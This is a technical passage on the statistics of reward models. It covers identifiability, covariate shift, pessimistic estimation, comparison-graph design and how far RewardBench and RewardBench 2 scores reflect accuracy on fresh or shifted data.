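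Features that always change together cause a similar problem. If the answer with one more warning also had one more step in every training pair, the labels would determine only the sum of the two features' coefficients. The fitted model could be very accurate on such pairs and still be quite wrong about an answer that adds warnings without steps.

### The precision of each direction

Most directions in feature space (a direction is any weighted combination of features) lie somewhere between fixed and free. For a large number of comparisons $n$, the covariance of the fitted coefficients is approximately the inverse of the information matrix,

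$$H = \sum_{i=1}^n P_i(1-P_i)\, z_i z_i^\top,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the model gives to A in comparison $i$. $H$ is also the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, so it measures how steeply the loss rises as the coefficients move away from the best fit. For a new pair with feature difference $z$, the variance of the predicted score difference is about $z^\top H^{-1} z$.

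A comparison contributes more to $H$ when the two responses' scores are closer. The factor $P_i(1-P_i)$ is 0.25 for a tie and only 0.018 when the scores differ by 4, because the label is then nearly certain in advance. The contribution also grows with the square of the feature difference. If the responses in 400 near-tied comparisons differ by one unit in one feature and not at all in the others, the information about that coefficient is $400 \times 0.25 = 100$, and its standard error is 0.1. If they differ by only a tenth of a unit, the information falls to 1 and the standard error rises to 1. Reducing it to 0.1 again would take 40,000 such comparisons.

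### When deployment pairs vary differently

Least squares gives an exact version of this. Suppose annotators also report how much better A is than B, as a number $g_i = \langle\theta, z_i\rangle + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$ (unrelated to the logistic function $\sigma(\cdot)$). *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) calls this the paired cardinal model. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose rows are the training differences $z_i$, which we assume are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{train}}$.

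Given $Z$, the least-squares coefficients have covariance $\sigma^2(Z^\top Z)^{-1}$, so the prediction for a new pair with difference $z_0$ has variance $\sigma^2 z_0^\top (Z^\top Z)^{-1} z_0$. Let $\Sigma_{\text{deploy}}$ be the average of $z_0z_0^\top$ over the pairs that arise in deployment. Averaging over those pairs turns the variance into $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{deploy}}(Z^\top Z)^{-1}\big)$. Averaging over training sets replaces $(Z^\top Z)^{-1}$ with $\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}/(n-p-1)$, as in the earlier Gaussian example, which gives

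$$\text{prediction variance} = \frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{deploy}}\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{-1}\big)}{n-p-1}.$$

The formula divides the deployment variance in each direction by the training variance in that direction. If the two distributions are the same, the trace is $p$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one for Gaussian inputs.

Suppose we have two uncorrelated features and 103 training comparisons, so that $n-p-1 = 100$. The first feature has a variance of 1 in the training pairs and the second a variance of 0.01. In deployment, both have a variance of 1.

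| Pairs | Variance from feature one | Variance from feature two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 0.01σ² | 0.01σ² | 0.02σ² |
| Deployment | 0.01σ² | 1.00σ² | 1.01σ² |

Including the noise in the new labels, the average error on a held-out benchmark from the training source would be $1.02\sigma^2$, within 2% of the best possible. In deployment it would be $2.01\sigma^2$, even though the true reward is unchanged and the linear model is exactly right. More data of the same kind would help slowly. Reducing the deployment variance to $0.02\sigma^2$ would take 5,053 comparisons, whereas 103 would have been enough if the training pairs had varied as the deployment pairs do.

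Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a similar result for a wide class of models that includes logistic regression. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Let $\mathcal I_{\text{train}}$ and $\mathcal I_{\text{deploy}}$ be the average information per comparison under the two distributions. If the model is correct and $n$ is large enough, the excess loss in deployment is, up to constants and a logarithm, at most $\mathrm{tr}(\mathcal I_{\text{deploy}}\mathcal I_{\text{train}}^{-1})/n$. They also prove that no other way of fitting the same labels can improve the worst case by more than a constant factor, so a better algorithm cannot in general replace comparisons in the neglected direction.

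Ge and colleagues find that if the model is wrong, weighting each training comparison by how much more common its inputs are in deployment can be better. Their guarantee for this method requires an upper limit on the weights, which the two-feature example doesn't have. A training pair whose second feature is one standard deviation from zero would get a weight of 0.16, and one at three standard deviations would get 8.6, so a few unusual pairs would dominate the fit. Ge and colleagues think it is increasingly realistic to assume a correct model because modern networks are so flexible. This argument is only partly convincing for reward models, because a large network can represent almost any reward function, but the model is still wrong if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry rule.

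### How a converging estimate can give a bad policy

Zhu and colleagues work with preference labels directly. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^\star\rVert_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}} \le C\sqrt{\frac{p+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma_{\mathcal D} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_iz_i^\top,$$

where $\theta^\star$ is the true coefficient vector. $C$ grows with the largest reward difference the model allows, because near-certain labels carry little information.

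The guarantee depends on the choice of norm. Here $\lVert u\rVert_\Sigma$ means $\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}$, and writing out the square gives

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^\star\rVert_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \langle\hat\theta-\theta^\star, z_i\rangle^2.$$

This is the mean squared error of the predicted score differences on the training pairs, so it is a fixed-design error without the label noise. It does not include errors along directions in which the training pairs never varied, however large those errors are.

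Zhu and colleagues construct a failure case with one prompt and four possible responses. The true reward has coefficients of −1 and 0.1 on two features, and a third feature is zero for all four responses.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Annotators make $n$ comparisons. All but one are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first coefficient. Response 3 is better by one unit, but under the Bradley–Terry model an annotator still picks response 2 about 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted first coefficient is positive, and a policy that chooses the highest-scoring response picks response 1 or 2 instead of response 4, losing at least one unit of reward. Zhu and colleagues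 prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ is, even though the error in the $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ norm goes to zero. They saw both effects in simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons.

The fault would barely lower benchmark accuracy. If $n$ is 1,000 and the benchmark is drawn from the same mixture of pairs, a faulty reward model that still ranks response 1 above response 2 is wrong on only one comparison in a thousand. On that comparison, its chance of agreeing with the annotator is 27% instead of 73%, which lowers its expected accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points.

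The example is contrived in that the share of informative comparisons shrinks as $n$ grows. If the share involving responses 2 and 3 stayed at 1%, the estimate would eventually become accurate. But a real reward model has thousands of features, and there may well be many directions in feature space along which only a few training pairs differ.

### Pessimistic estimation

Zhu and colleagues' remedy keeps the same estimate and changes how the policy uses it. They draw a confidence set around $\hat\theta$, which contains all the coefficient vectors that are reasonably compatible with the labels. They then value each policy by its lowest average reward over that set, and choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest. For a linear reward, the pessimistic value of a policy $\pi$ is

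$$\hat J(\pi) = \langle \hat\theta, m_\pi\rangle - f\,\lVert \Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1/2} m_\pi\rVert_2, \qquad m_\pi = \mathbb E_x[\phi(x,\pi(x))] - v,$$

where $f$ is the radius of the confidence set and $v$ is a fixed reference vector. (If $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ has no inverse, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.) The penalty is large when the policy's average features lie in a direction that the training pairs rarely varied.

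In the four-response example, take $v = 0$ and suppose that the confidence set contains the true coefficients, as it does with high probability. The pessimistic value of response 1 is then at most its true reward of −0.9, regardless of the single unlucky label. The value of response 3 is exactly zero. The value of response 4 rises towards 0.1 as comparisons of responses 1 and 2 accumulate, because these comparisons determine the second coefficient. The pessimistic policy may therefore choose response 3 when data are scarce, which gives 0.1 less reward than response 4, but it switches to response 4 once there are enough comparisons.

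The general guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the pessimistic policy's loss relative to the best policy $\pi^\star$ is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{p+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\cdot\;\big\lVert \Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1/2}\,m_{\pi^\star}\big\rVert_2.$$

The second factor is the concentrability coefficient, which must not be too large for the coverage condition to hold. In the earlier example, the training pairs have variance 1 in the first feature and 0.01 in the second. The coefficient is 1 if the best policy's average response is one unit away from $v$ in the first feature, and 10 if it is one unit away in the second. The second case requires a hundred times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this dependence on coverage, dimension and sample size by more than a constant factor.

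A pessimistic estimate requires good coverage only of the best policy, or of whichever policy the developer wants to match. The plain estimate also requires enough coverage of bad policies to avoid overrating them. The reference vector $v$ is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first feature never varies and so can't affect the choice, but with $v=0$ it can make the coverage coefficient arbitrarily large. Setting $v$ to either feature vector removes the problem.

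The method doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, where the features change during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy serves a similar purpose, because it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. This is plausible if the training responses came from that starting policy. But KL divergence penalises a move in a well-covered direction as much as an equally large move towards responses without labels.

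### The comparison graph

Shah and colleagues study the same question without features. Each of $d$ items has its own quality score, and only comparisons link one item's score to another's. They treat the pairs as a fixed design and represent them as a graph in which each node is an item and each edge joins two items that annotators compare. $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is then the graph's Laplacian. The graph must be connected, because otherwise one could add a constant to every score in one part without changing the probability of any label.

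If we treat responses as nodes in a graph and comparisons as edges, no edge connects responses to different prompts, and a new response has no edges at all. A reward model can score a new response only through features it shares with labelled ones, so all the model's predictions about unlabelled responses depend on those features being the right ones.

The variance of the estimated difference in quality also depends on the shape of the graph. The table gives this variance for ten responses in the paired cardinal model, with 900 comparisons divided equally among the edges.

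| Which pairs annotators compare | Average over compared pairs | Least certain pair |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 0.01σ² | 0.01σ² |
| One response with each of the others | 0.01σ² | 0.02σ² |
| Each response with the next in a chain | 0.01σ² | 0.09σ² |

A test on the compared pairs would show no difference between the designs. But in the chain, the estimated difference between the two ends is the sum of nine estimated steps, so their errors add up.

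Shah and colleagues prove the general version for preference labels. The squared error in the Laplacian norm is of order $d/n$ for any connected graph. The ordinary squared error, summed over all the scores, is of order $d^2/n$ for the first two designs in the table but at least of order $d^3/n$ for the chain. A barbell, two densely compared groups joined by a single edge, does as badly as the chain. A similar graph could easily arise if annotators mostly compared an old language model's responses with each other and a new model's with each other. When labels are limited, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a sparse but well-connected graph, because comparing every pair takes too many labels.

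### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers can often choose which pairs of responses to compare. According to *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024), they usually sample several responses to a prompt from the initial policy and pick two at random. Optimal design instead chooses pairs to optimise a criterion based on the information matrix. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the matrix, which minimises the volume of the confidence set. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance over a pool of candidates.

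The gain can be large. Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons in the paired cardinal model, and each pair differs by one unit in one of two features. Splitting the comparisons 99 to 1 between the features gives the two coefficient estimates a total variance of $\sigma^2(1/99 + 1/1)$, or about $1.01\sigma^2$. Splitting them equally gives $0.04\sigma^2$. Zhu and colleagues describe a sequential version, in which the developer always labels the pair whose feature difference the earlier comparisons cover least.

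*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead favours nearly tied pairs as the most ambiguous, and proposes a new design objective with a bound on the number of labels needed. This preference is partly justified, since the factor $P(1-P)$ in the information matrix is highest at a tie. But two nearly identical responses are also nearly tied, and their $z$ is close to zero, so labelling them adds almost no information. The most informative pairs have similar scores but different features.

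All these criteria require a list of the pairs or directions that matter. A design that covers the initial policy's responses well gives no assurance about responses that the policy would rarely write.

### Guarantees for neural reward models

The results so far mostly assume a linear reward with known features. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has a term that depends on the reward's curvature and doesn't vanish as $n$ grows. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

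Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a bound that does go to zero. Their result is for random design, so the loss of reward is averaged over new prompts. The reward model is a fully connected network fitted to $n$ labels by maximum likelihood. Prompts are points in a $d$-dimensional cube, the set of possible responses is finite, and the rewards for each prompt sum to zero, which fixes the free constant. The true reward is bounded and has smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of times it can be differentiated). The comparison graph of the responses must also stay well connected as the data grow. Luo and colleagues point out that without this condition, a falling loss on preference labels would not guarantee that the reward becomes accurate.

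They show that the reward lost by choosing the highest-scoring response shrinks, apart from logarithms, at least as fast as

$$n^{-\beta/[(d+2\beta)(3-2\alpha)]},$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher if the best response is seldom nearly tied with another. With $d = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, halving the bound takes about two million times as much data when $\alpha$ is near 0, and 128 times as much when it is near 1. For inputs with a thousand dimensions, which is modest for a language model, the rate has no practical meaning. Since this is an upper bound, real reward models may learn much faster, and presumably do.

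The role of $\alpha$ is compatible with the advice to label near-ties. When the best response is far ahead, a moderately wrong reward still ranks it first, so the coefficients can be estimated less precisely. A near-tie is still more informative about those coefficients. Luo and colleagues also report an experiment in which ambiguous labels increased the loss, but they created the ambiguity by replacing the true choice probabilities with random ones between 0.4 and 0.6, so those labels no longer depended on the reward. The experiment therefore shows that bad labels are harmful, and it provides little evidence about real near-ties.

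The guarantee leaves out much of what makes deployment different from a benchmark. It assumes that prompts come from the training distribution, so it doesn't cover new kinds of prompt. It also requires a fixed set of responses, each with its own comparisons, whereas a language model can write responses that no annotator has seen. The theory assumes that training finds the best-fitting network, and it doesn't model pretraining, which is probably the main reason real reward models need so few labels. The experiments are also simple, using random ten-dimensional prompts, two possible responses and a reward built from sine functions.

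## What a frozen test set says about a fresh sample from the same source

Even on fresh data from the benchmark's own source, a reward model's error can differ from its benchmark error because of sampling and reuse of the test set. RewardBench 2 is documented well enough to estimate both effects roughly.

### The construction of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a chatbot should wholly or partly decline. Malik and colleagues wrote the Ties prompts with some help from AI models.

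| Domain | Items | What makes a response correct | How the makers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It has no factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program tested the constraint, and people checked each item |
| Math | 183 | It reaches the right answer | Language models voted on the answer, and people checked each item |
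| Safety | 450 | It declines a harmful request | A language model applied a rubric, and people checked each item |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not a slightly different one | People checked the method, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | It is any one of several right answers | People checked the items by hand |

In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must rank the correct one first. A Ties prompt has several correct answers, as when it asks for a colour of the rainbow. The Ties score depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and on whether the margin between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

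All these steps are part of the source $D$, so a fresh sample would have to pass through the same filters, with the same judges deciding which responses are correct.

### Sampling error

If a reward model's true accuracy on the source is $a$, and the makers draw $m$ items independently, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m}}.$$

The standard error is 1.0 percentage point for a reward model with 75% accuracy on 1,865 items. On the 160 instruction-following items, 42% is a typical score for a good reward model. The standard error of that score is 3.9 points, and its 95% interval runs from about 34% to 50%.

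The formula gives too small a standard error when items resemble each other. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses the same 164 coding problems in six programming languages, which makes 984 items. At 90% accuracy, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage point if those items were independent. If a reward model that failed a problem in one language always failed it in the other five, the standard error would be 2.3 points, the same as for 164 independent items. The actual standard error is presumably somewhere in between.

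The overall score of RewardBench 2 needs its own calculation because the domains have equal weight but very different sizes. An instruction-following item counts about three times as much as a Focus item. For an average of six independent domain scores,

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{6}\mathrm{SE}_d^2}.$$

Malik and colleagues' best reward model scored 76.1, with a standard error of 1.1 points if we treat the Ties score as an ordinary accuracy. If every item had equal weight, the model would have scored 80.3, with a standard error of 0.9. The three smallest domains contain 24% of the items but contribute 82% of the original score's variance, so adding a thousand Focus items would barely make that score more precise.

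### Comparing two models

The top two reward models in Malik and colleagues' table scored 84.1 and 82.1, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. If the two errors were unrelated, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a 2-point lead could easily be luck.

But both models answered the same questions. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference, so the comparison should use only the items on which they disagree. If the first model alone is right on $b$ items and the second alone on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/m$, with standard error

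$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{m}}.$$

Suppose that, of 1,865 items, only the first model is right on $b = 75$ and only the second is right on $c = 38$. The first model leads by 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.6, which is strong evidence that it is better on this source. With $b = 337$ and $c = 300$, it also leads by 2.0 points, but the standard error is 1.4. A reader can't tell these cases apart from the two overall accuracies. Lambert and colleagues released the scores for every RewardBench response, so anyone can compare models item by item there. On RewardBench 2, the comparison would be done within each domain and the results combined as above.

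### Selecting the best of many models

These standard errors apply to a reward model that was chosen without looking at its test score. Suppose 100 reward models all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the errors in their test scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 77.5% on average, but on a fresh sample that model will average 75%. The average gap grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5 points with 10 models to 3.2 points with 1,000.

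When the best of many reward models is chosen by its test-set score, that score tends to overstate its accuracy on a fresh sample. The excess is usually smaller in practice than it would be if the models were equally accurate and their errors independent. Reward models tend to fail on the same hard items, and a correlation of 0.75 between their errors would halve the excess. Real differences in accuracy also reduce it, because the top scorer is then more likely to be a more accurate model. If true accuracies were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 100 would score only about 0.8 points too high.

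Researchers routinely select models and training methods by their test scores. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and list the best one for each combination of base model and training data, so the listed scores are probably a little higher than they would be on a fresh sample. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores. The standard Bradley–Terry loss scored highest, at 93.8, but three others were within 0.4 points, and the standard error of such a score is about 0.5 points. The result is a good reason to keep using the Bradley–Terry loss, but weak evidence that it is better than those three.

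### Reusing the test set

Choosing among 100 finished models inflates the test score much less than using each score to design the next model. For example, a developer who never reads the prompts could generate 1,000 lists of random guesses for a benchmark of 2,985 pairs, the size of RewardBench, score each list, and reverse every list that scored below 50%. The best single list would score about 53%. A majority vote of all 1,000 lists would score about 68%, because each list is slightly better than chance on these pairs and the vote combines those advantages. With $k$ lists and $m$ pairs, the expected accuracy of the vote is about $\Phi\big(\sqrt{2k/(\pi m)}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. On new pairs, the vote's expected accuracy would be 50%.

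No real developer does this, but repeated tuning against the same scores can leak information in a similar way. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *The Reusable Holdout* that ordinary statistics assumes analysts fix their procedure before they see the data, and repeated tuning breaks that assumption. Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) analyses in detail. The developer has access to the held-out data only through Thresholdout. When the developer requests a model's accuracy, the algorithm compares the accuracy on the training set with the accuracy on the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, and the developer learns almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with some random noise and deducts one unit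 from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results.

KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) describes an experiment in which the method prevented overfitting. The experiment was modelled on Freedman's paradox, where variables that are pure noise look useful after selection. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of "bad" hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of held-out items. This is still far better than an unprotected test set, which the voting trick defeats with a number of lists proportional to $m$.

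Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for public competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the same participant's previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the score it shows. They proved that the leaderboard stays accurate even when participants adapt to it, and tested it on real submissions to a contest on the website Kaggle. A participant with many accounts can weaken the guarantee. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of test items required is proportional to the number of accounts and to $1/\epsilon^3$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the error takes eight times as many items.

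Neither method can protect RewardBench or RewardBench 2, because anyone can download the items and the labels. Some researchers openly use some of the items for development. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) develops its method on 100 items from each of five RewardBench 2 domains and tests on the remaining 1,263. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses the first 130 examples in each RewardBench category as training data. Both test on separate items, which is sound practice, but their scores aren't strictly comparable with scores on the full benchmarks.

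Image recognition offers some evidence on how much harm comes from reusing a test set. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on the same public test sets for years before Recht and colleagues built new ones. Each extra point of accuracy on an old test set went with more than one extra point on the new one, whereas the gains would have shrunk if much of the apparent progress had come from reuse. The classifiers did score lower on the new test sets, which Recht and colleagues attribute to slightly harder images, even though they had followed the original procedure closely. These results are fairly reassuring about reuse, but they also mean that a careful attempt to resample the same source can produce a noticeably different test set.

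### The fall from RewardBench to RewardBench 2

Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. One possible explanation is overfitting to the older benchmark, since developers had more than a year to tune against it. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four main sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning) and takes many of its prompts from existing chatbot tests.

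Malik and colleagues see a possible sign of this, which they call metric capture. The two benchmarks' scores were less correlated for other developers' models than for their own 17. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) adds that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. The difference in correlation is only weak evidence of metric capture. Other developers' models differ in type and training, and the best of them have very similar RewardBench scores. Both would lower the correlation even without any tuning. Malik and colleagues also deliberately trained three of their own models on flipped labels, which widens the range of scores and raises the correlation from about 0.90 to 0.97.

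The size of the drop is poor evidence of overfitting, because the scores of the 14 normally trained models in that set also fell by 15 to 27 points, with an average of 19. Malik and colleagues tuned their models for downstream performance or trained them as open-ended exploration. Other researchers had assembled the Skywork data and tested it on RewardBench, but even the scores of the seven models that didn't use it fell by about 20 points on average.

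Part of the fall must come from the format. Suppose a reward model ranks the correct response above any given incorrect one 90% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, it would rank the correct response above all three incorrect ones 73% of the time, which is 17 points lower even though the reward model is the same. Without independence, its accuracy could range from 70%, if each incorrect response beats the correct one on a different tenth of the items, to 90%, if all three do so on the same tenth.

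The content is also harder. One of Liu and colleagues' reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, fell from 93.8 to 75.8, and the domain scores show where it lost the points:

| RewardBench section | Score | Closest RewardBench 2 domain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | 91.4 | Focus | 93.2 |
| Safety | 92.0 | Safety | 94.2 |
| Reasoning | 96.1 | Math | 70.5 |
| None | – | Factuality | 73.7 |
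| None | – | Precise instruction following | 40.3 |
| None | – | Ties | 82.6 |

The model did slightly better on the new versions of Chat Hard (now Focus) and Safety, even though the prompts were new and each had three incorrect responses instead of one. If it had mainly learned the quirks of the old benchmark, its scores should have dropped there too. The comparison isn't exact, since the Focus items may be easier than the old trick questions, but it suggests that most of the fall in its score comes from mathematics and the three new domains.

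The ranking of models did change, however. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public datasets, and their scores fell by 16 to 35 points from RewardBench to RewardBench 2. The model trained on Infinity-Preference scored higher than one trained on a preference mix for OLMo 2 on RewardBench (88.1 to 84.2), but lower on RewardBench 2 (61.0 to 66.7). Overfitting could cause such a reversal, but so could training data that are weak in the new domains.

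### Overlap with training data

Contamination, the presence of test material in training data, can inflate a score more directly. The RewardBench team warned Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in their Skywork collection might overlap with the benchmark. Most of these prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset generated by a Llama model, and the team suspected that Llama's training data had included the benchmark's prompts.

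Liu and colleagues then searched several datasets for prompts that share long word sequences with RewardBench:

| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, first version | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, after removal | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |

The overlap was widespread, but removing most of it did not lower the scores. After retraining, the smaller Skywork model rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the larger one from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing the remaining matches made almost no further difference. The increases are about one standard error, so they are weak evidence that cleaning the data helped. But if contamination had greatly inflated the original scores, they would have fallen after retraining.

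One likely reason is that the search was for shared prompts, and a reward model that has seen a test prompt with other responses hasn't seen which of the two test responses is correct. Leaked responses and labels would be far more damaging. To reduce that risk, *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) draws test items from the validation splits of existing datasets, which developers usually leave out of training, though nobody can guarantee this.

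Liu and colleagues raised their larger model's score to 96.8 by filtering the data further, but they write that it is unclear whether such scores reflect overfitting or a better reward signal.

### Label noise and the accuracy ceiling

So far the labels have counted as correct. When they record one person's preference, even a perfect reward model will often disagree with them. Suppose that, for every pair in a test set, a share $q$ of annotators prefer the more popular response, and that each label comes from one annotator picked at random. A reward model that identifies the more popular response with probability $a$, regardless of who labelled the pair, will have a measured accuracy of

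$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

The ceiling is $q$, which a reward model reaches when $a = 1$. Two annotators agree with each other less often than that, at a rate of $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. With $q = 0.7$, they agree 58% of the time.

Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for older human-preference test sets at 60 to 70%, because annotators disagree. If the ceiling is 70%, a reward model with a measured accuracy of 68% matches the majority preference on 95% of pairs, and one with 64% matches it on 85%. A real difference of 10 points is then measured as only 4, while the sampling error stays about the same. Detecting the difference as reliably as with clean labels would take roughly six times as many pairs.

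This is one reason both versions of RewardBench favor items with a verifiable answer. Label errors still matter near the top of the scale. The leading reward model scored 98.4% on Focus, so it missed about eight of 495 items. Since the makers did not check every Focus item, some of those eight misses could come from wrong labels.

Removing disputed items makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also changes the source being sampled. Malik and colleagues discarded about 30% of their factuality items because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about which response was accurate. If a reward model were 80% accurate on the items they kept and 60% accurate on those they discarded, it would be 74% accurate overall. Its accuracy on a fresh sample filtered the same way would still be 80%.

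## Error on new kinds of prompts and responses

Even if nobody optimises against it, a reward model in deployment may have to score responses whose topics, languages or styles are missing from the benchmark. The effect of these differences is hard to predict from a single benchmark accuracy, because it averages over several kinds of comparison, and their proportions may be quite different in deployment.

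### A misleading cue

Suppose the longer of two answers is often, but not always, better. Reward model A relies heavily on length, and reward model B relies on it very little.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the longer answer is better | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy where the longer answer is worse | 55% | 78% |
| Benchmark, where the longer answer is better in 80% of comparisons | 83.0% | 79.6% |
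| Deployment, where the longer answer is better in 40% of comparisons | 69.0% | 78.8% |

If the longer answer is better in a share $s$ of comparisons, overall accuracy is

$$a(s) = s\,a_{\text{agree}} + (1-s)\,a_{\text{conflict}},$$

where $a_{\text{agree}}$ and $a_{\text{conflict}}$ are the accuracies in the first two rows. Model A leads by 3.4 points on the benchmark and trails by 9.8 in deployment. Its accuracy falls by 14 points, while model B's falls by less than one. The order changes at $s = 70\%$.

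Ordinary training can easily produce a model like A when length and quality usually change together, as warnings and steps did in the earlier example.

The first two rows of the table are more useful to a developer than the third, because they can be used to calculate the accuracy for any share. The calculation assumes that both accuracies stay the same in deployment, which may not be true if the long answers there are much longer than any in the benchmark.

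### Style against substance

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured these accuracies separately. They collected 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code, with one correct and one incorrect response to each. GPT-4o wrote most of both the correct and incorrect responses, so a difference in the writer's ability rarely revealed which response was correct. GPT-4o also rewrote each response into a short version, a detailed version in plain text, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

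Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the three "easy" ones the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the three "hard" ones the incorrect response does. The prompt and the substance of each response stay the same in all nine.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
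|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best average score of the nearly 40 reward models Liu and colleagues tested, but it did worse than chance on hard comparisons and was right on only 28.4% of those in mathematics. SOLAR underrated elaborate answers, so not every reward model shares Skywork's bias towards them.

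The reversal in the invented example also occurs with these real accuracies. When the two responses differ in style and the correct one is more elaborate in 80% of comparisons, the Skywork model's accuracy is 80.5% and Nemotron's is 76.0%. When the correct one is more elaborate in only 40% of these comparisons, their accuracies are 63.6% and 66.1%. RM-Bench's average gives easy, normal and hard comparisons equal weight, which is a reasonable convention but not an estimate of how often each occurs in any product.

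A benchmark can also accidentally contain a cue to the correct response. In the mathematics items of the first RewardBench, every correct solution has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one has it under the heading "Answer". In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats and left the solutions otherwise unchanged. The accuracy of a later version of the same Skywork model fell from 95% to 73%, while InternLM2-20B's went from 94% to 95%. Nobody could have told from the original scores that only the Skywork model depended on the format.

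### Edits that should not change the ranking

The swapped format is one of 28 edits that Wu and colleagues made to RewardBench items. They tested ten of the highest-scoring public reward models on the benchmark as of December 2024. Most of the edits affect both responses equally, so even an edit that makes the text worse should leave the ranking alone. These are some of the results for the Skywork model:

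| Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random Twitter handle | 92% | 90% |
| Delete one character in 30% of words | 91% | 88% |
| Paraphrase the prompt and both responses | 91% | 75% |
| Replace letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| Label each line of the correct program "bad" and each line of the incorrect one "good" | 93% | 22% |

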